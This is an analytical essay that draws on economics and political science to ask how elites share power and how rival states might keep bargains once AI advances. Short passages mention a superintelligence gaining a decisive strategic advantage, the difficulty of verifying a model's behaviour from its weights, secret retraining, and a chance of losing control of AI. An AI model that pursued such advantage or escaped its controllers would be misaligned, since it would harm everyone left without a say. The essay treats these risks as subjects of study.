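Rulers have needed their people to pay tax and also not to revolt. England in the 1830s offers an unusually good test of how much the threat of revolt mattered. In the autumn of 1830, farm labourers across the south and east of the country began burning hayricks and smashing the threshing machines that had taken away much of their winter work, in what became known as the Swing riots. The 1831 election was largely about whether to reform Parliament, and the Reform Act passed the next year.

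Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within ten kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies and found that candidates who favoured reform won a larger share of seats where there had been more riots. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites share power to avoid revolution. The few hundred thousand men who could vote seem to have become more willing to share power after seeing violence for themselves.

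As is usual in such studies, places with riots may have differed in other ways. A later paper by the same two economists, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (Aidt and Franck 2019), also complicates the finding. It examined how members of Parliament voted in March 1831, when the reform bill passed by a single vote. Unrest in towns had some influence on them, but rural unrest did not. Peaceful campaigning and the hope of gaining seats also mattered.

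The rioters gained very little. The courts hanged 19 of them and transported nearly 500 to Australia, and the Reform Act gave the vote mainly to middle-class men. But the rioters had frightened the voters while machines were making the labourers' work less valuable. People can lose their importance to the economy and still be dangerous, as long as the government can't easily stop them. Automating the police would therefore threaten that leverage more than automating farms would.

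Armies are a more direct case of rulers needing people. In *War and Endogenous Democracy*, Ticchi and Vindigni (2008) observe that many countries extended the vote during or just after major wars. They argue that a mass army is useful only if the conscripts fight hard, which they won't do without something to fight for. The elite could break a promise to share wealth once the war ended, just as it could break one made under threat of revolt once the threat passed, so it offers the vote instead. Their theory predicts that democracy is most likely when the foreign threat is moderate. If the threat is small, the elite doesn't need to offer anything, and if it is very large, the elite will need its soldiers for so long that they can trust its promises without the vote.

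Britain seems to fit the theory that conscription leads rulers to share power. In 1918, after two years of conscription, it gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many servicemen from the age of 19. Russia is a problem for the theory because it introduced universal military service in 1874 but had no elected national parliament until 1906, after losing a war and nearly having a revolution. These examples can't separate the effect of conscription from the other effects of war, such as bankrupting governments and discrediting kings.

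There is better evidence on why armies grew. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that railways made huge armies possible in the nineteenth century, and that precise long-range weapons made them less attractive in the late twentieth. The later change is a rough test of what happens when rulers need fewer soldiers. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and most of western Europe had followed by the early 2010s, but nobody lost the vote as a result. Either the vote had come to depend on other things, such as the taxes people paid and their belief that they had a right to it, or the effect is slow. Professional armies still consist of people who can refuse orders, so this is also weak evidence about what would happen with an automated army.

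### When being needed made people less free

So far the evidence has mostly supported the idea that rulers share power when they depend on their people's labour. But the most valuable workers have often been slaves. Planters in the Caribbean and the American South needed labour desperately, so they bought people and forced them to work. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that we should expect this when land is plentiful and workers are scarce. Free peasants would leave to farm for themselves, so landowners who want to live off other people's work have to stop them from leaving.

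The Black Death is the famous test of whether scarce labour makes workers freer. It killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's population in the mid-fourteenth century, which made the surviving workers much more valuable. English landowners tried to hold wages down by law, with the Statute of Labourers of 1351, but villagers left for better offers, and serfdom had largely died out by about 1500. East of the river Elbe, in Prussia, Poland and Bohemia, lords had more success tying peasants to the land, and serfdom grew harsher, mostly in the fifteenth to seventeenth centuries. That timing means the plague can't be the only cause, but the harsher serfdom does show that scarce labour didn't guarantee freedom.

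Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011) explains how the same shortage could have opposite results. In the model, an employer can spend money on "guns", which means anything that makes leaving worse for a worker. If a peasant could earn 10 in a nearby town, his lord would have to offer him about 10 to stay. But if the lord hires riders who catch most runaways, leaving might be worth only 4 to the peasant, and the lord can keep him for 4. The riders are worth hiring if they cost less than the 6 they save.

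Suppose a plague kills half the workers. Grain becomes more expensive, so the lord wants more work from the peasant and has more reason to pay for riders. But the town is short of workers too, and its employers offer higher wages. In the model, the lord pays the peasant only when the work succeeds. If the peasant has a better alternative, the lord must pay more for each success, so he settles for less effort and gains less from coercion. Coercion increases only if the shortage raises the price of grain by more than it raises the value of leaving.

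On this account, peasants in the west did better because they had more towns and rival employers to run to. The historian Robert Brenner put more weight on politics, especially on how well villages could organise against their lords, but both explanations imply that western peasants were better able to refuse their lords' demands.

Klein and Ogilvie (2017), in *Was Domar Right?*, tested Domar's prediction on 11,349 villages in Bohemia in 1757 and found that lords did demand more forced labour where there was more land per worker. All of these villages were already under serfdom, so the study shows the effect of labour scarcity when people can't easily leave, but provides little evidence about how they became serfs.

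Until 1875, a worker in industrial Britain who broke an employment contract could go to prison. *Coercive Contract Enforcement* (Naidu and Yuchtman, 2013) found that when demand for textiles, iron or coal rose, employers prosecuted more workers. After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties, wages rose more in counties that had had more prosecutions, and responded more strongly to demand. The need for workers that had once led to prosecutions now led to higher pay, which suggests that being needed helps people only when they can also refuse to work.

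This changes the argument from dependence in two ways. First, keeping people employed wouldn't be enough to protect them if they couldn't quit, organise or move. Second, automation removes a reason for oppression as well as a reason for restraint. Nobody would have an economic reason to enslave people whose work was worth less than their food. That would be a gain, but it wouldn't help people who depended on others for food.

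### Cheaper repression

Repression has already started to become easier. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched Chinese government contracts for facial recognition with records of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest since the early 2010s. Local authorities bought more facial-recognition systems after protests in their area. The paper tested whether the systems worked by looking at the effect of good weather, which makes people more likely to protest. Good weather led to a smaller increase in protests in places that had already bought more of the technology. The companies that won the contracts also became more innovative, including in products for ordinary customers, so repression and technical progress may support each other.

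The main weakness is that the records of unrest come from news reports. If the authorities became better at keeping protests out of the news, the data would show less unrest even if people protested as much as before. Also, the systems only identified people, so human police officers still had to arrest them.

Facial recognition has since spread abroad. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same researchers, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import the technology from China, especially in years of unrest. The paper didn't find this pattern for AI from the United States or for other advanced Chinese technologies.

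A ruler who doesn't know who his enemies are may have to keep everyone reasonably content, but one who can identify them can arrest them and spend less on keeping everyone else content. Xu (2021), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, compared Chinese counties before and after they adopted digital surveillance. Arrests of activists and spending on public security went up, and provision of public goods went down. Counties that adopted surveillance early may have been unusual, but this is the closest evidence there is for the prediction that cheaper repression leads to less sharing.

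### Rich democracies and poor dictatorships

Like Acemoglu and Robinson, Boix (2021) thinks in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* that support for democracy depends on how much the winners of an election would take from the losers and on how hard it would be to shut people out of politics. He adds that growth from automation could make rich people less worried about taxes, because someone with a vast fortune would hardly miss part of it.

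Boix is fairly optimistic about rich democracies because few have failed. Of the 69 democratic breakdowns he counts between 1800 and 2007, half were in countries with incomes below $2,500 per person and none were in countries above $10,000. But in 2020 V-Dem, a research project that rates democracies, reclassified Hungary as an electoral autocracy, even though its income was well above $10,000 per person. The more basic problem is that rich democracies have also needed educated workers, so we can't tell from their record how much of their protection came from wealth and how much from that need.

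He also thinks that elections help democracies to repair themselves. If AI put many people out of work, politicians who wanted to keep their seats would have to respond, whereas a dictator could ignore the problem. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, fear that inequality could instead give the rich more influence, which they would then use to block policies that would reduce it. Boix takes this danger seriously too. The richest 0.01% of American households supplied between 10% and 15% of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40% in 2012.

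The evidence from oil and surveillance better supports Boix's view that a country's starting point matters. Norway already had voters and courts that could control its oil money, while the Chinese authorities faced few such limits on their use of cameras. Boix expects AI to strengthen rulers mostly where they are already unaccountable, and he expects strong democracies to restrain its use. His argument about democracies is more convincing if machines replace most workers but companies still need highly skilled ones, which he considered the most likely outcome when he wrote in 2021. Even then, he warns, companies that employed only a small part of the population might stop supporting public spending on schools and health.

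## When powerful actors keep a bargain with one another

A court can seize money from a company that breaks a contract. Two states with automated armies have no court above them, so a promise not to sabotage each other's data centres will last only as long as both prefer keeping it to breaking it. An agreement that lasts for this reason is called self-enforcing. Rival factions inside one country are in the same position if each controls its own machines and none obeys the courts.

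### Repeated dealing

The simplest reason to keep a bargain is that the other side can retaliate. Suppose two states decide every year whether to sabotage each other's AI systems. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3 that year. If only one sabotages, it pulls ahead and gets 5 that year. Its rival then stops trusting it, and the two sabotage each other every year from then on, each getting only 1 a year.

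Call the payoff from cooperating C, the payoff from cheating once D, and the yearly payoff during the punishment that follows P. Patience is a number δ between 0 and 1. A state with a δ of 0.9 values a payoff next year at 90% of the same payoff now. Keeping the bargain for good is worth C/(1 − δ), and breaking it is worth D + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good when

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P).

In the example the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. A state with a δ of 0.9 is well above it, and gets 30 in total by keeping the bargain and 14 by breaking it. The punishment needn't last for ever to deter this state, because it would gain an extra 2 once by cheating but lose about 3.4 in present value from two years of mutual sabotage.

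If the sabotage does so much damage that the victim never recovers, and the cheat gets 4 in every later year, the formula gives a minimum δ of 2, which is impossible. Patience makes the problem worse, because a patient state gives more weight to the later years of getting 4 instead of 3. With a δ of 0.9, cheating is worth 41, while keeping the bargain is still worth 30.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Expecting to meet every day for years doesn't deter either from shooting, because the victim couldn't retaliate.

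### When one side is getting stronger

A bargain can also fail because one side expects to be weaker later. War is wasteful, so there is nearly always some way to divide what is in dispute that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that one reason states sometimes fight anyway is that a state growing stronger can't make a believable promise about what it will do with its strength.

Suppose two states are in dispute over something worth 1 in total. The rising state has a 0.5 chance of winning a war today and will have a 0.9 chance next year, when its automated weapons factories open. War would cost each side 0.1. If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.4. If it waits, the rising state will be able to get 0.9 − 0.1 by fighting, so it won't settle for less than 0.8. That leaves the declining state with 0.2 at best, and it attacks. In this one-off version,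 the declining state attacks when

p₂ − p₁ > c₁ + c₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, and c₁ and c₂ are the two sides' costs of war. Here the shift is 0.4 and the costs add up to 0.2.

Both states would be better off if the rising one promised to divide everything equally for good. But both know that it would have every reason to demand more next year. This problem arises even though neither state has lied or misjudged anything. Fearon adds that fear of the peace it would later have to accept can be enough to make the declining state fight, even if it doesn't fear an attack.

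In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) derives a general result that fighting breaks out when power shifts by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. He finds the same mechanism in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of democracy, where citizens in a recession are in the position of the declining state.

In Fearon's own version, the disputed good yields benefits every year, and the rising state makes all the demands. The declining state attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where c is its cost of war. With the chances above and a δ of 0.9, the left side is 0.31 and the right side is 0.01c, so the declining state would attack even if war cost it a full year's benefits. Costs matter less than in the one-off version because the winner of a single war collects the benefits in every year that follows.

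A large advantage from striking first can destroy a bargain in a similar way. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1, whoever attacks first has a 0.7 chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Either state can then expect 0.6 from a surprise attack, so each needs at least 0.6 to keep the peace, but there is only 1 to divide. Fearon doubts that this has caused wars by itself. European leaders in July 1914 had extreme ideas about the value of attacking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks first-strike advantages more often make other disputes harder to settle, because they leave fewer deals that both sides would accept.

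Sometimes the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. Computer chips could be an example, because a state that gives some up today will be weaker in the next negotiation. Fearon showed that in his model a series of concessions doesn't end in war if small concessions shift power only slightly, because the two sides can keep adjusting the bargain. War starts only if power shifts suddenly. Powell adds that if war destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, the jump in the chance of winning has to be at least d/(1 − d). If war would destroy a fifth, the chance of winning has to jump by at least 25 percentage points.

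A rising state can also avoid the war by limiting itself. If the state in the example built fewer factories, so that its chance of winning rose to 0.65, the shift would be 0.15 and its rival would have no reason to attack. The rising state could then count on at least 0.55, compared with the 0.4 it would expect from a war now. But it would have to limit itself before the factories opened, which is one reason people are interested in deals struck in advance.

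### Why three rivals may spare one another

With more than two rivals, some can join forces against the rest. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, model actors who have different amounts of power and can't make binding promises. In the simplest case, any group with more than half the power can throw out everybody else for good. Every actor wants to be in the group that ends up ruling and to have as large a share of its power as possible. A group is stable if no smaller group inside it could take over and then be stable itself. When several stable groups could take over, the one with the least total power does, because its members get larger shares than they would in the others.

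Suppose three actors, A, B and C, have power 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them could remove the third, but no pair is stable, because the stronger member has more than half of the pair's power. If A and B removed C, B would then remove A. A foresees this and refuses to join. The same reasoning rules out the other pairs, so all three leave one another alone.

If a fourth actor with power 0.5 joins, the other three throw it out, because they are stable without it and each gets a slightly larger share. The newcomer can't save itself by helping the 3 and the 4 against the 5. With the 5 gone, the 4 would still be stronger than the 3 and the newcomer combined, so the 3 would be in just as much danger as before.

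If the fourth actor has 1.5 instead, the result is different. The actors with 3 and 1.5 together have 4.5, enough to stop the actor with 4, so the actor with 3 can help throw out the actor with 5 without fearing that it will be next. The group of 1.5, 3 and 4 has 8.5, more than half of the total 13.5, and none of its members has more than half of the 8.5. Two other groups of three would also be stable, but they have more power in total (10.5 and 12). The smallest group wins because its members each have a larger share of the power in it. The actor with 3, for example, has 35% there and would have 25% in the group of 3, 4 and 5.

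| Power of the actors | Who stays | Who loses their place |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | Nobody |
| 0.5, 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5, 3, 4, 5 | 1.5, 3, 4 | 5 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6.5 | 3, 4, 5 | 6.5 |
| 3, 4, 8 | 8 | 3, 4 |

The last two rows apply the same definitions to stronger actors. An actor with 6.5 loses its place because the other three can do without it. An actor with 8 has more than the actors with 3 and 4 combined, so it can rule alone. An actor is in the most danger when it is the strongest but cannot beat all the others together.

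The fourth actor is useful to the actors with power 3 and 4 once its own power is above 1, which is the gap between them. It needs only enough power to change who wins a fight, not enough to win one alone. This matters for people whose work has lost most of its value. If an organised public could still decide a contest between, say, a government and two AI companies, one of them might want it as a partner, but none of them would have a use for a public with no power.

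A little power is not always enough, however. The actor with 0.5 does no better than an actor with nothing, and the fourth actor would lose its place if its power fell from 1.1 to 0.9. People's leverage could therefore shrink for years with little political effect and then suddenly stop working. The model also treats the actor with 1.5 as a single decision-maker, but a hundred million people can act as one only if they have parties, unions or some other way of organising. And it assumes that everybody knows how strong everybody else is.

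### How AI changes the numbers

Advanced AI would affect most of the inputs to these models, and not always in the same direction. One such input is how long cheating goes undetected. If a state can cheat for k years before its rival notices, it collects D each year, and the condition for keeping the bargain becomes δᵏ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P). In the sabotage example, a state with a δ of 0.8 would keep the bargain if its rival could catch it within three years, but not if the rival needed four.

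Violations could become harder to detect because AI is more difficult to count than planes or missiles, and tests of its capabilities are often unreliable, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an online essay that applies Fearon's theory to AI, notes that satellites can help estimate the size of a data centre but can't show which algorithms it is running. It suggests that spies inside a rival's leading project could fill much of that gap. AI might also help inspectors monitor arms agreements, so its overall effect on detection is uncertain.

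States may not want to reveal their strength even when doing so could prevent a war. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Japan's chief of staff put the chance of victory at fifty-fifty if the attack began immediately, while Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Russia refused to compromise partly because it didn't believe Japan would dare to fight. Fearon explains that Japan couldn't correct this mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast and proof would have given away the plan. A state with a powerful cyberweapon would face the same problem, because demonstrating the weapon could show its rival what to repair.

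Faster attacks make a bargain harder to keep if they stop the victim from responding. Governments could answer by automating retaliation, and Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating nuclear launch decisions. Prompt retaliation would deter cheating, but it would also give people less time to notice a false alarm. If the agreed punishment were permanent, and a false alarm had a 5% chance of triggering it each year, the bargain would last about twenty years on average, even if nobody cheated. Shorter punishments would do less harm after a mistake.

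Whether powerful actors keep a bargain depends above all on whether a first strike could be final. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* puts the chance above 50% that a country which alone developed superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could get its way against every other country and stay on top indefinitely. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think it is not at all clear that such an advantage is possible. The leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which is much harder than winning most battles. If a rival had 200 nuclear warheads, a strike that destroyed 95% of them would leave ten.

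AI might be able to find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to build a missile defence that stops every missile. Fearon's gunslinger example shows what would follow if it could, but he doubts that it will. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that countermeasures could defeat these methods and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Nobody can test this yet, but the nuclear powers have an advantage because they need only a few of their weapons to survive an attack. A rebel movement or a small country without such weapons has no comparable protection. Rendall and colleagues also warn that a mistaken fear of a first strike could still make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

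AI makes promises harder to believe for two further reasons, which Patell and Guest call the power shift and type shift problems. The power shift problem is that a penalty large enough to restrain a country today might be trivial once that country is far richer and stronger. A government that wanted to dominate its rivals could therefore behave perfectly until the penalty no longer mattered. The type shift problem is that intentions change. A president may sincerely promise restraint and then lose office, or find restraint less appealing after gaining enormous power.

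The essay on AI and war considers better lie detectors, which would help if a president were dishonest, but not if an honest president's successor wanted something different. The essay also suggests a superintelligence that would refuse to help its own country disempower others. This would deal with a change of president, but rivals would need to know that nobody could secretly retrain the system. That would be difficult to check, because an inspector can't tell what a model will do just by having access to its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Rivals might get further by training an AI together and giving it the power to enforce their agreement, though they would then have to trust the way they had trained it.

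Promises don't have to be perfect to prevent a war, however. Patell and Guest note that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leading state is about to get one, or that the leading state would use it to destroy anyone. In the factory example, suppose the declining state thinks there is only a 40% chance that its rival's odds will rise from 0.5 to 0.9. The expected shift is then 0.16, less than the combined costs of 0.2, so the declining state waits. Modest reassurance can be enough when the danger is uncertain, but the same reassurance would fail if the declining state were sure of the shift.

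Disobedient AI could make a bargain easier to keep, because racing ahead would then be dangerous for the winner too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does, or a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too. In the example where cheating wins outright, a state with a δ of 0.9 gets an average of 4.1 a year from cheating and 3 from restraint. If the cheat had a 27% chance of losing control of its AI and getting nothing, restraint would be slightly better.

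Fearon thinks a small number of states should be able to solve a pure trust dilemma by talking. But the states would have to agree that the risk was that high. A government that put it at 10% would still want to race, and its rivals would have to allow for that. If engineers later made AI reliably obedient, this reason for restraint would disappear.

### Protecting the weak as a precedent

Some people hope that strong actors would protect even the powerless out of self-interest. A government that is strong today could be weak in thirty years. If it helps establish a rule that the strong don't destroy the weak, that rule might one day save it.

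The coalition model doesn't support this. The actors with powers of 3, 4 and 5 throw out the actor with a power of 0.5 without putting themselves in any new danger. The actor with a power of 3 is safe because neither of the other two can remove it without leaving an unstable pair, whether or not the weakest actor has been thrown out. The three could even agree on a rule against throwing actors out that protects only those with a power of 3 or more.

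Something like this happened to Poland. Russia, Prussia and Austria each took part of its territory in 1772, and two more partitions took the rest by 1795. The three powers used Polish land partly to keep a balance among themselves, and did not protect Poland as a way to discourage others from dividing them up.

The precedent might still matter if it had enough effect on how others behaved. Suppose protecting the weak would cost a ruler 1% of its income. The ruler thinks it has a 10% chance of becoming weak itself, and that setting a good example would make whoever was then strong five percentage points more likely to spare it. The example would then raise its overall chance of survival by half a percentage point. If it valued survival as much as its whole income, it would pay at most 0.5% of that income, which is less than the protection would cost. A ruler would be more likely to protect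 the weak if doing so cost less, but one who felt sure of staying strong would still have no reason to pay anything.

A better version of the argument rests on reputation. Patell and Guest cite research suggesting that a state with a record of restraint finds it easier to reassure others. Rivals might therefore watch how a government treats people who can't fight back, as some evidence of how it would treat them if they too became helpless. When protection is cheap, treating people badly reveals much more than treating them well, because even a ruthless government could afford to treat them well for appearances. Rivals would have good reason to fear a government that let its people starve to save a thousandth of its income.

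This gives a government that wants its rivals' trust a reason not to be openly cruel. The reason is weak if the government can easily hide its cruelty or if its rivals are cruel too. It would also weaken as promises became easier to verify. A state that could inspect its rival's weapons and rely on machines to enforce their agreement would have much less need to know whether the rival was kind to anyone else.

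## Managed competition among powerful actors

Two states that have promised not to attack each other can still compete for customers, allies, minerals and orbits, and one may become so strong that the other can no longer hold it to that promise. Because no higher authority enforces the rules, the parties rely on one another to punish cheating. Managed competition therefore needs rules that not only prevent attacks but also keep each party strong enough to help with enforcement.

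Managed competition differs from unrestrained rivalry, in which a party may win however it can, and from a single world authority, in which one body has the decisive force and the former rivals become something like its provinces. It seems closer to antitrust law, which also sets rules for rivals, but antitrust law has courts and police behind it and lets losers disappear. US law also permits a monopoly won purely by making a better product, whereas managed competition would end if one party grew strong enough to ignore all the others, whether it did so by honest means or by attacking them.

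### What the rules would have to cover

Governments are the obvious parties to managed competition. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly any mental task as well as people) as a contest between the United States and China. But governments may not control the companies that build it. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that AI firms and the state have yet to settle who governs the technology. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk while American forces were using the company's model to support operations in Iran.

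A practical test of whether an actor needs its own obligations under a bargain is whether it could make the bargain fail by itself. A government that can shut down a company's data centres can take responsibility for the company's compliance, but the company needs its own obligations if the government's army depends on its software.

The rules would forbid attack, sabotage and secret military build-up. They would also have to forbid absorbing a rival, even in a friendly merger. In the coalition model, actors with power 3, 4 and 5 leave one another alone. If the two weaker actors merged, their combined power of 7 would let them dominate the third, so the third needs a veto over the merger.

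Inspectors would do best to track things that are hard to hide, such as chips, electricity use, factories and rocket launches. They would also have to visit more often as growth sped up. An annual visit may be enough when an arsenal grows 5% a year, but if automated factories can double it every three months, it could grow sixteenfold between visits.

Some plans would limit the speed of the race as well as its methods. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describe a scenario where the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI rapidly builds better AI. In this scenario, superintelligence does not arrive until 2040, which leaves time to work on alignment and to spread the technology's power widely.

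Penalties could escalate from the loss of trade or chip supplies to the parties jointly destroying an illegal factory. They should stop short of destroying the offender, because a party that expects destruction has nothing to lose by fighting. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a proposal for managing the transition, warns that states facing lasting dominance by a rival might decide that crippling its AI projects was their safest remaining option. A right to inspect, backed by a limited penalty, would give them a less dangerous option.

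New weapons would make old rules obsolete, and it is hard to find a good way to amend them. Requiring unanimity would let the owner of a new weapon block a ban, while majority rule would let three parties out of five disarm a fourth. One compromise is to let two-thirds of the parties ban a weapon, but to require a party's consent before the others reduce its guaranteed rights. The rules could also ban any new kind of weapon by default until inspectors know how to count it.

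Newcomers are harder to deal with. The parties could admit them by a fixed rule, as English football does when it promotes three clubs to the Premier League each season, or decide case by case, as team owners do in the big American leagues. If they never admitted anyone, a rising company or a breakaway region would have to stay weak or arm in secret. But a generous entry rule encourages copying, and software can be copied very quickly. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, explains that if every new person or AI receives resources from a common pool, the population is likely to grow until resources run short. Those that reproduce most come to dominate.

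Suppose five parties are each entitled to at least 5% of the total. If one of them makes fifteen copies of itself, there are twenty members, their guarantees use up the whole total, and the copier and its copies hold 80%. The guide's solution is for creators to endow their offspring out of their own resources, so that a party gains nothing by splitting, no matter how many pieces it splits into.

### Races nobody wants and rivals who want to race

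Rivals who can make believable promises should be able to end a race that only wastes resources, such as an arms race or a rush to settle space in which each side uses up fuel and raw materials to arrive first.

An actor, human or machine, that values growth for its own sake has no reason to accept a rule that everyone should grow more slowly. It might still accept a border if war would delay its growth.

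Expansionists may not have an advantage. Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, discusses the idea that actors with good aims can do whatever their rivals do to gain influence. The name comes from a proof in the mathematics of games, in which the first player could use any winning strategy the second player had. If a ruthless company gets rich by building robot factories, a kinder one can do the same, differing only in how it eventually uses the wealth. On this assumption, kind actors who start with half the world's resources should end up with about half.

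The assumption fails if kindness slows an actor's growth. Suppose two actors start with 100 each, and whatever they invest doubles every year. One invests everything, so it grows 100% a year. The other spends 5% of its wealth each year on looking after people and invests the rest, so it grows 90%. After twenty years, the first has about 74% of their combined wealth and the second has 26%, and the second's share keeps falling towards zero.

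The result is very different if looking after people takes a fixed amount of resources. If the kinder actor uses 5 every year, it has 190 after one year and 370 after two, while its rival has 200 and 400. The kinder actor's share never falls below 47%. An expansionist therefore gains little by neglecting a population of fixed size. It gains much more against a rival whose citizens want a constant fraction of everything or want most of the solar system left untouched.

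A kind actor may have other disadvantages. It has to protect humans, who can die in a plague, and it may stop to think about a risky decision while a careless rival goes ahead.

*Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* describes a game in which fear of disaster makes one side surrender. Player A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and a disaster for both at 0. Player B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of disaster. If A passes, B gets a similar button, and if both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

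B would press, because pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and passing only 1.5. A can therefore expect 1.8 from pressing, 1.2 from passing and 2 from surrendering, so it surrenders. It does so despite having the first move and an equally good button, because it would find B's victory tolerable, while B doesn't care whether A wins or everyone loses.

If expansionists do have an advantage, the other parties would have to stop them from arising or limit how fast anyone may expand. These powers are alarming because somebody would have to decide which new companies, movements or minds were too intent on growth, and suppress them while they were still weak. The result could be a tyranny, or a world where nobody may try anything new, though people who support such limits usually imagine wise ones. The limits would also have to work inside each party, because organisations that seek money or power for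 some purpose can come to want it for its own sake, and the ones that do may grow fastest.

A world left to expansionists might also be less bleak than it sounds, because they would need intelligence to build spaceships, and consciousness may come with intelligence. But nobody knows whether it does, and the risk of a terrible outcome is serious enough to justify considering some limits despite the dangers.

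The limits could be looser if territory is easy to defend. An attacker in space would have to send a great deal across vast distances, while whoever arrived first might be safe after spending a small part of its resources on defence. One rough guess puts the chance that defence is this easy at 80%, which would leave about a fifth of the future's value at risk from expansionists. However, the most efficient structures in space may be too big to dodge a projectile. Easy defence would also reward whoever arrived first, and expansionists would be in the greatest hurry to get there.

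### Unequal growth under fair rules

A party can outgrow the others without being ruthless, perhaps just because it has better engineers or more sunlight. The slower party in the example above wouldn't feel poor, since after twenty years it would be about 376,000 times as rich as when it started. But it would have only about a third of its rival's wealth, after starting out equal.

At ordinary growth rates, a small proportional difference in growth between rivals hardly matters. If two equal economies grow at 2% and 1.8% a year, the faster one has only 51% of the total after twenty years. But if three equal parties grow at 100%, 90% and 90% a year, the fastest has more than the other two combined after fourteen years. The other two could then no longer count on being able to punish it for breaking the rules.

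A country's growth rate could also depend on the size of its economy. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the idea that once machines do the work, a country can turn its output into more machine workers, which produce still more output. Forethought illustrates this with the formula Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is starting output, t is time and k is a constant. If k is 0.001 and t is in years, a country that starts with an output of 60 initially grows 6% a year, and one that starts with 40 grows 4%.

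| Year | Output of the larger country | Output of the smaller country | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The formula gives infinite output within 17 years, so it must stop holding at some point. Forethought calls its analysis speculative and notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

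Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States has about 25% of world output, and if the countries with the other 75% traded among themselves, they would be the larger economy and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. Forethought thinks the United States could also pass that threshold alone, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would be a little over 70%.

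Copying is a bigger obstacle, because a country at the frontier has to invent things, while the others can take its products apart or hire people who know its methods. Forethought expects that American AI would probably instruct workers in, say, German factories, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. The robots built there would then be in Germany, where they could build more robots. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales its own companies wanted to make. Forethought thinks it might do so if a small group had seized power, or if an alliance of democracies wanted to outgrow authoritarian states.

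Copying could also become harder. A commenter on an online copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI systems did the research and no human knew the secrets. Even a small country with a long enough head start could then outgrow everyone, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo.

However, the head start might be less of an advantage. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that a state with AGI would still have to find valuable and cost-effective uses for it before gaining any power from it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) raises the possibility that bottlenecks slow AI down and competitors soon catch up. Open trade and copying would help keep the parties balanced, but governments often restrict both for security.

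Members of a bloc that outgrew everyone else might fear the precedent this set. If 51 out of 100 equal actors leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. In the coalition model, this fear protects only some actors. With 100 actors of almost equal power, the stable groups have 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 or 63 members. Each number is one more than twice the previous one, so the smaller group is just short of a majority within the larger. A group of 51 would hold back, but a group of 63 could safely throw out the other 37.

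A country could make a temporary technological lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so whoever controlled the rest would dominate the economy even after others had copied their technology. A country with 60% of world output might take 60% of these resources, or nearly all of them if arriving first gave it a large enough advantage.

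A November 2026 podcast in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter discusses why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. It also covers whether the United States could use that lead to lock rivals out of space, and how those rivals might fight back, for example by hacking or by striking launch sites. Dominance in space might break nuclear deterrence. Avi Parrack, one of the guests, expects the United States to develop the ability to do this but not use it. The parties would be wise to agree on shares of space before any of them could take all of it.

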